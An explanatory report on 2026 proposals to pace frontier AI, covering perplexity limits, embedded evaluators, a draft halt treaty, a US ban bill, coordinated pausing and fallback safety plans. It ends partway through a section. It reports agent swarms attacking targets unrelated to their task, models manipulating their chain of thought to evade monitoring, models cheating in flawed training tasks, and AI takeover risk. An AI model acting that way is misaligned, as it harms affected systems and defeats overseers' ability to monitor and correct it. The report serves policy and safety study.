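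By September, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic were also calling for a slowdown. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared "safety bars" that companies would have to clear before continuing development. He suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. The same month, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

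*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

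He proposed three steps, which do not have to happen in strict order:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

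Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. The other two depend on other companies and on governments.

On November 30, Amodei outlined legislation based on the plan, with five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and would slow progress at the frontier more broadly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. The timing was partly political, as Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, though the White House may resist their bills (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as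 Democrats eye oversight*).

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. As Constantin points out, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to one that did not.

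### How a limit would work

To work, a limit needs a measure of capability, a threshold on that measure, safeguards a company must have before crossing the threshold, a way to check both the score and the safeguards, and someone to decide whether the company may proceed.

Suppose several companies agree to score their models on the same test, where a lower score means a more capable model, and set the limit at 0.70. To go below 0.70, a company must show that its monitoring catches at least 95% of planted sabotage attempts. One company plans a training run that it expects to finish at 0.69. Inspectors review the forecast and test the company's monitoring, which catches only 88% of the attempts. An outside panel tells the company to wait. In the meantime, the company can train other models down to 0.70, and it can start the larger run as soon as its monitoring passes.

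With this kind of limit, the companies know what would trigger a pause and what would end it, which are two of the questions that make a pause hard to agree on. It also gives each company a reason to improve its monitoring, since that is how it gets permission for the next run. But the 95% figure would be very hard to choose. If the companies set it too low, the limit would do little, and if they set it at a level nobody knows how to reach, the limit would become an indefinite pause.

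OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In September, Pachocki said this was becoming urgent because OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and its tests indicated that this method was becoming less reliable. Models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and as the first stage of training improved, they could do more without writing any reasoning.

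### Perplexity

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) proposed it on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In the second, developers use reinforcement learning and related methods to train it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures only the result of the first stage.

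To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability, p, that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e raised to the power of the log-perplexity

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.625 and 0.25, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2. Researchers also call log-perplexity "cross-entropy loss" or "pretraining loss".

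overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% at 0.69. These steps look small for such large differences in ability. A limit would therefore have to be precise, because an error of a few hundredths could matter a great deal.

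Companies may also have little time to choose a level. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, it falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

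This trend warrants caution. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own codebase and acknowledges that the sample is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI may not have adjusted for a change in how it divides text into tokens. Splitting the same passage into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict, so a model's score per token gets worse even if it predicts the whole passage equally well.

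### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve and a response to OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

His first objection is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these figures:

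| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper one.

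Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure. Unlike most tests, this limit would give them a reason to want a worse score. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes the objection that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. For example, suppose a model at 0.76 is altered to give one token in every hundred a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.5. Its log-perplexity rises by 0.085, to about 0.845, which is more than halfway back to GPT-4's score. If that token were an unusual punctuation mark, users might hardly notice.

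A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce a misaligned model. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practices on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. For example, a model may learn to cheat if a task rewards it for passing a test by any means.

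The first objection is sound, but it applies to a limit based only on loss. Pachocki suggested limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and he listed the neglect of later training as a weakness of the proposal. The capability index may also favor models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning, because such training works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and many benchmarks use such tasks.

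Kaplan and Pachocki disagree more deeply about which kind of progress is more dangerous. Gains from pretraining let a model do more without showing its reasoning, so a limit on perplexity would target abilities that are especially hard to monitor. Models trained with reinforcement learning at least write down much of their reasoning, but the training can also teach them to cheat. It is unclear which problem is worse, and a limit on either kind of training would push companies toward the other.

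### How much a perplexity limit would slow AI

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He studied open-weight reasoning models, whose perplexity outsiders can measure. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If scores normally rose ten points a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would gain about five.

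Ivanov treats this as the most a limit could achieve, because companies would move staff and computing power into the later stages of training. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. But halving the pace would be valuable because it would double the time available for any safety work that could not be rushed.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, reached a similar view by a different argument in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit. They also worry about "overhang", progress that companies discover during a slowdown but do not use until it ends. If a limit held models at 0.76 for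 six months while researchers kept finding better methods at the 2026 pace, a company could go straight to about 0.68 once the limit lifted, and a thief or defector could do so sooner.

Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think people would probably notice flagrant gaming, the companies could amend the rule over time, and almost every way of slowing down creates some overhang. A temporary delay is harmful overall only if the faster progress afterward does more damage than the extra time prevents. This seems right, though it depends on companies being willing to strengthen a rule after they have invested in ways around it.

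### Other measures

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had proposed a related set of measures in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

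| Measure | What it would add to a limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Developers can forecast it before a large run | Ignores reinforcement learning |
| Computing power used in training | Leaves records that inspectors can check | Falls out of date as methods become more efficient |
| Combined benchmark score | Covers all stages of training | Known only once the model exists |
| Ability to evade monitors | Tests a specific danger | A model might hide the ability |
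| Share of research done by AI | Tracks recursive self-improvement | Depends on how people define and rate the work |

Governments have mostly set thresholds by computing power, as California did at 10²⁶ operations. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, so a limit at that level would have missed them. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred perplexity as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

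The combined benchmark score comes from item response theory, which is also used to design exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of results, so it can compare models that took different tests. This helps when companies retire old tests and add new ones. But companies could game this score, as they could perplexity. A company trying to stay under a limit could test its model poorly, for example by giving it too little time on each problem.

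Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This kind of figure tracks what people fear about recursive self-improvement more closely than any benchmark does. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and two companies could easily disagree about what it means for AI to "lead" a project. A limit on the share of AI-led research would need an outside definition, and probably outside raters.

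None of these measures is good enough alone, but they have different weaknesses, so a company would find it harder to evade several at once. A plan might use perplexity to decide whether a large training run may start, and the other measures to decide what the company may do with the finished model.

### A waiting period

Amodei's legislative outline also includes the 60-to-90-day wait that Anthropic asked Congress to consider, during which a company would not use a new frontier model for AI research. The wait would limit how a company uses a model, not how it trains one.

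Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and building the next model would take six months at the old speed. If researchers use the new model immediately, the work takes three months. If they wait three months before using it, they do half of the work at the old speed and the rest in another month and a half, so the wait delays the next model by one and a half months. If the new model made research five times as fast, the work would take 1.2 months without the wait and 3.6 months with it, a delay of 2.4 months. The wait therefore causes the longest delay when AI contributes most to its own development, which makes it well suited to a capability jump.

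The rule has practical problems, too. An inspector would need to see which models a company's researchers and agents were using, hour by hour. The rule would also have to cover release, since otherwise a rival could buy access to the new model and use it for the research its developer had put off.

### Embedded evaluators

Someone has to check that companies follow these rules, and the proposals increasingly give that job to embedded evaluators. In Amodei's version, the evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the alignment of its training process as well as its finished models. He bases the idea on the banking supervisors who work inside some large banks.

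Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, including internal processes, systems and data. Such access could reveal things that a test of a finished model would miss. For example, evaluators could read the training code to see whether a company had tampered with a model's perplexity score. Larsen and colleagues also suggest that auditors give a model extra training to bring out abilities that the company had deliberately hidden. During a waiting period, evaluators could check usage logs for the new model. If they could also compare a company's total computing power with its recorded jobs, they could ask about any large gap.

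The evaluators would still miss some things. A company could run a secret project on computers they did not know about, or have a partner run it. Even good access does not guarantee a clear answer. Much of the redacted evidence in METR's October assessment of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organizations uncertain.

There is no common rule for who pays the evaluators. If each company hired its own, evaluators could lose work by being strict. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took fees from the banks whose securities they rated. As of 2025, METR avoided this by not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had accepted free access to models and computing credits. But a few donors may not be able to pay for continuous work at every frontier developer. It would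 be better to charge all the companies a levy and have an independent body assign the evaluators. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already works this way, charging fees to the banks it supervises.

Evaluators could also become too friendly with the people they work beside every day. American bank regulators rotate some of their examiners partly for this reason, but AI evaluators would be harder to rotate because few people have the necessary skills.

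Embedded evaluators who objected to a training run could tell the company and, within limits, the public, but they could not stop the run. In the October assessment, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to state whether its findings depended heavily on that material. This right prevents a company from quietly removing the basis of a conclusion it dislikes. When a bank supervisor finds a serious problem, the supervisor's agency can order the bank to fix it. Embedded evaluators have no comparable authority behind them, so their objections would matter mainly if a law or an agreement among the companies required a pause when they objected.

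### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done so far

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, published its loss curve and released its first measurements of AI-led research. It has also delayed its next frontier training run by six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei describes the company's voluntary actions as first steps toward following his own framework and hopes to formalize them over time.

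OpenAI has announced embedded assessments by four outside organizations and published perplexity scores for 13 models. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. OpenAI also cites its September pause as a slowdown that put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI and Anthropic currently each measure loss on their own data and in their own units. Outsiders can therefore compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves but not their heights, and a limit of 0.70 would mean different things at each company. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a common test set. The set would have to stay secret, because a model trained on its passages would predict them unusually well. The companies would also have to agree on how to count tokens, though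 measuring loss per character instead of per token would solve most of that problem.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly accepted a numerical limit on its own training, even a temporary one. Mowshowitz called on Google and the other frontier developers to publish their scores as well. If they do not, OpenAI and Anthropic might agree on a limit without knowing how close their rivals are to it.

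### Whether the leaders should set the pace

One criticism of these proposals is that the companies with the most to gain from AI should not decide how fast it develops. A freeze would protect their lead, and expensive safety requirements might keep out smaller rivals. The choice of measure can also favor some companies over others. A limit on perplexity would be hardest on a company whose main strength was pretraining, and a limit on overall capability on the company with the best complete model.

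Critics also doubt that the companies are sincere about slowing down. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes Pachocki's call for a slowdown as odd coming from the research chief of the company that releases models fastest. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he does not think greatly accelerating such research is the right collective choice. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic, by racing toward superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, encourages its rivals to run both races. He also considers the company's idea of "the top" badly inadequate.

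Amodei largely agrees that companies should not regulate themselves, which is why he wants legislation. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The companies also have information nobody else has. Outsiders could not know how quickly OpenAI's perplexity was falling until OpenAI told them, and a government would probably set a poor limit without such data.

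The criticism is therefore strong when companies want to set a limit or judge their own compliance, and weaker when they offer data and suggest measures. OpenAI's proposal falls between these cases because it leaves the final limit to society but suggests both the measure and the basis for the first threshold. Support from the leading companies also matters because they would find it harder to fight a rule they had publicly asked for.

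### Whether the extra time would be useful

Another criticism is that companies might waste the time a slowdown gives them. Kaplan warns that during a limit on pretraining, they could look for better ways to train models, a risk Lorica (2026) also highlights in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Once the limit ended, they would progress faster than before, perhaps with no better safeguards.

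Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. OpenAI's September pause offers some support for this on a much smaller scale, since staff used it to find and fix several unknown security flaws in less than two weeks. But engineers know how to look for security flaws, and progress on alignment is much harder to schedule.

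Pachocki argues that extra time would not necessarily produce better safety methods, because much of the progress on alignment and monitoring has come from progress in AI generally. For example, researchers could monitor chains of thought only after they had built models that reason in writing. If the next important safety method depends on a more capable model, a slowdown would delay both the method and the danger. Pachocki also thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems from dangerous AI. He therefore wants to combine slowdowns with automated safety research.

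This is a reason to slow down selectively, but companies may still have more to learn from the models they already have. OpenAI reports that its ability to monitor its current models is declining. If a slowdown ended only when monitoring reached an agreed standard, rather than on a fixed date, it would also be harder to waste, because a company that neglected work on monitoring would have to keep waiting. Regular figures on how each company divides its computing power could show whether the resources freed by smaller training runs were going to safety research or to developing better training methods.

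## Plans written by outside researchers

Outside researchers have written more complete plans than the companies have. These range from a worldwide halt backed by military force to advice for one company with a few months' lead, and they differ mainly in how much political will they assume. The most demanding plans would restrain every developer but need support from governments that do not yet want them, while the most modest could start immediately but would restrain almost no developers.

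### A treaty to halt development

The most demanding plan is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable until people know how to build superintelligence safely. They think this could take decades. In their view, even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt, and many experts put the chance at around that level.

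The treaty would limit training runs by the total number of computing operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Above 10²³ operations, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ training operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in California's law. Even DeepSeek's V3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴, would have been over the limit. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

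To prevent secret training, each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters of AI chips into declared facilities. The rule covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone who kept one at home could run small experiments but could hardly exceed the main limit.

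Inspectors at the declared facilities would use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the work that operators reported. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onward, which is feasible because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

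Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so the treaty would also restrict research. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments might be able to track many of them.

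A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. It could respond to violations with extra monitoring or sanctions. As a last resort, any country in the coalition could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state had signed. The attacker would normally have to announce what it was targeting and when it would stop. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and could still be attacked afterward.

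A weakness of the draft is that either of its two main parties, the United States or China, could block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory, because such inspections need the council's consensus. Each could still rely on its spies and the threat of force.

The 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues suggests conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers would need a multi-year record of solving the problems they take on, and experts would have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. The conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. These conditions are much harder to measure than a benchmark score, and either council member could veto a decision that they had been met.

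Politics is the most obvious obstacle. In September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but think leaders would act if they understood the danger. They suggest building up to the treaty in stages. The two countries could start with a joint declaration and research on verification, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

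The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened. But a gradual approach conflicts with Scher and colleagues' own warning that delay makes the treaty harder to enforce. Once existing models can do AI research, inspectors have to check what people use them for, which is much harder than detecting a new training run. In August 2025, they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for this to matter. A year later, Claude was leading part of Anthropic's research, so the draft treaty probably needs stronger controls on the use of existing models.

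Some people also fear that governments would abuse the power to track researchers and control computing. The outside researchers accept that this could happen but think a race is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That is a good reply if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off, the world would have accepted the surveillance for little benefit.

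### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before building a system and get its approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI.

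*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, the ban would include much of what companies call AGI.

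In practice, the bill's list of six "precursor" traits could matter more than either definition. Nobody could develop, own, fund or use a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the ability to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to modify its own functions. The ban would also apply to models that a company uses only internally.

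Existing models may already have these traits. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Read literally, the bill would therefore outlaw the leading models immediately. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The bill would indeed allow many simpler systems, but his statement leaves unclear what would happen to the frontier models people already use.

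In November Casar called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. That bill would still need a workable definition of recursive self-improvement, which the September bill mentions only once and does not define. A ban on any AI help with research would cover ordinary coding assistants, while a ban on full automation might not apply until a company had almost no people doing the research.

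Critics also object to an American pause without an international agreement. Casar responded that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That supports regulation but does not address foreign competition. The bill does direct the government to seek agreements with other countries. If those talks failed, a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, according to a 2025 estimate by Scher and colleagues.

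### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed something much closer to a shared safety plan among companies. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyze the capability, and developers put precautions in place.
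5. Developers resume when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

The third step matters most because neither the Seoul commitments nor OpenAI's September pause required rivals to stop too. If everyone pauses, the company that finds the danger can report it honestly without falling behind.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause, which need different amounts of political will. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests. Governments could require the tests and pauses by law.

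Coordinated pausing could create a new conflict of interest. One company's failed test would stop every participant, so they would all benefit from easy tests. If five companies each ran one test a year with an independent 10% chance of triggering a pause, the chance of at least one pause in a year would be about 41%. Each company would be stopped by another company's result far more often than by its own, and might push for a higher threshold for pausing even if it trusted its own models. A common auditor would help only if the companies could not choose its tests or replace it for being strict.

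Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust law an especially serious obstacle. The mandatory version of their plan avoids this obstacle but needs a legislature to act, so it loses much of the advantage of a plan that companies could adopt among themselves.

### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on governments' fear of one another. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta. They argue that if one country came close to gaining lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. A rival might begin with covert hacking and, if that failed, bomb the data centers. Each country would expect this, so it would hesitate to seek such dominance.

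*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper also recommends that governments keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and make their own countries more competitive, for example by manufacturing more chips at home. The strategy requires governments to make credible threats, but not to trust each other or sign anything.

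AI that does its own research with little human help would be one of the likeliest reasons for an attack, because it could turn a small lead into a decisive one. A developer might therefore have to slow down because its government feared a foreign response, even if no company had agreed to a pause. The threat of attack gives the strategy a penalty, which most agreements among the companies lack.

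The plan's trigger is much harder to recognize than a missile launch, because a rush toward superintelligence could look like ordinary research. Suppose a real rush happened in one year out of twenty, and a country's spies would detect it 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. If the government acted on every alarm, about half of its attacks would hit ordinary research. If it waited for more certainty, it might act too late.

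Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to sabotage. They suggest reducing the danger of escalation by making clear in advance what responses would follow and by putting big data centers far from cities. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence is better than the alternatives and doesn't have to work exactly as it does with nuclear weapons.

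The comparison with alternatives is fair if the only other choice is an unrestrained race. The draft treaty also ultimately relies on the threat of force, but its inspectors would give both sides better information before either used force. Countries could also pursue both plans, practicing deterrence while they negotiated inspections.

### Plans that assume little help

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he asks what companies should do if one of them has an AI as good as its best researchers by about 2027. He assumes no major scientific breakthrough in safety before then, because a plan that needs one could fail completely.

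Hobbhahn sets two minimum goals. The company has to keep its model's weights and research secrets secure. It also has to make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not successfully scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals without being caught. If the company meets both goals, people could use that AI to help solve the harder problems. Security also protects the time available for this work, since a rival that stole the model would immediately erase the leader's advantage.

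Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes how the best strategy changes with the amount of help available. For each plan, he guessed the chance that AI would eventually take control from people.

| Plan | Political will it assumes | Time for safety work | Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement | About ten years | 7% |
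| B | The US government makes lead time for American companies a top priority | One to three years | 13% |
| C | The leading company will spend much of its lead on safety | Two to nine months | 20% |
| D | Ten to thirty concerned employees have about 3% of the company's computing power | Little or none | 45% |

Plans A and B mostly depend on governments, and Plans C and D on companies and their staff. Greenblatt's estimates are personal judgments. They imply that moving from Plan D to Plan C would cut the risk by 25 percentage points, and moving from there to an international agreement by another 13. If Greenblatt is roughly right, persuading the leaders of one company to take the danger seriously could achieve more than half of the risk reduction that an international agreement would.

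That would be true only if the company that changed its mind had a lead it could use. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly tied, so a careful company might have only weeks before a less careful one caught up, though its unreleased models could be further ahead.

Scher and colleagues reject plans that rely on AI to do much of the alignment research, calling this approach "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that systems capable enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust. Hobbhahn and Greenblatt do not really dispute this. Hobbhahn offered a rough draft partly because he was worried that companies had published so little, and Greenblatt's own estimates make Plan A much safer than Plan C. They argue that a company should know what to do if the safer plans never become available. This is convincing,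 as long as having a fallback does not lead companies to stop asking for something better.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests preparations that need only modest government support. CAISI would write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and work with industry to develop verification technology, including a data center whose activity outsiders could fully check. These steps would not slow anyone down, but the more demanding plans depend on such technology. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought secure remote monitoring of chips would take another two to five years to develop, so a government that started only once a crisis began would probably not have it in time.

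### One case under three plans

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can do most of the company's research. The company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs eight months to build safeguards it trusts. The table shows what would happen under the draft treaty, under coordinated pausing with a shared auditor, and under Greenblatt's Plan C.

| | Draft treaty | Coordinated pausing | Plan C |
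|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told | The treaty's technical body, the United States and China | The auditor and the other participants | Nobody outside the company has to be |
| Who must stop | Every developer in the coalition | The developer and the other participants, for related work | Only the leader, by its own choice |
| For how long | Until the council agrees to end the halt, possibly decades | Until the developers meet the safety threshold | Until the lead runs out, at most about six months |

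The developer would probably have broken the treaty before it made the discovery, because training such a model would almost certainly take more than 10²⁴ operations. Its government would have to report the training run and stop it if it was still going. Using the finished model to design a better one would also count as banned research. The developer could not resume even if it had adequate safeguards after eight months, because the treaty's conditions for ending the halt concern the whole field. It would lose its lead, but its rivals in the coalition could not overtake it.

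The result of coordinated pausing depends on whether the agreed tests cover AI research. If they do, the auditor informs the other participants and everyone stops the related work. They can all resume after eight months if the safeguards are good enough. A company outside the agreement that was six months behind would be two months ahead by then. Rivals would also learn from the warning that automating research was possible, which might tempt some of them to leave the agreement.

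Under Plan C, the company could keep the discovery secret and use its lead for safety work. After six months, it would still need two more months to finish the safeguards it wanted, but its rival would have caught up, so it would have to choose between continuing without the missing safeguards and falling behind. Greenblatt's plan might still have reduced the risk considerably, because some safeguards would be ready and the company could use the new model to help build the rest.

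Anthropic came close to this situation in November, when it announced that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing plan might not have applied even if companies had agreed to it, because it begins when an existing model fails a test, and Anthropic was partly looking ahead to future models.

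## Whether agreements can keep up as capabilities spread

An agreement restrains only the developers that join it or that a government can compel to follow it, and other developers tend to catch up within months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. An agreement among the leading companies can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but probably cannot prevent it. How much the delay helps depends on whether the risk comes mainly from whoever is furthest ahead or grows as more people get the capability.

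### How a capability spreads

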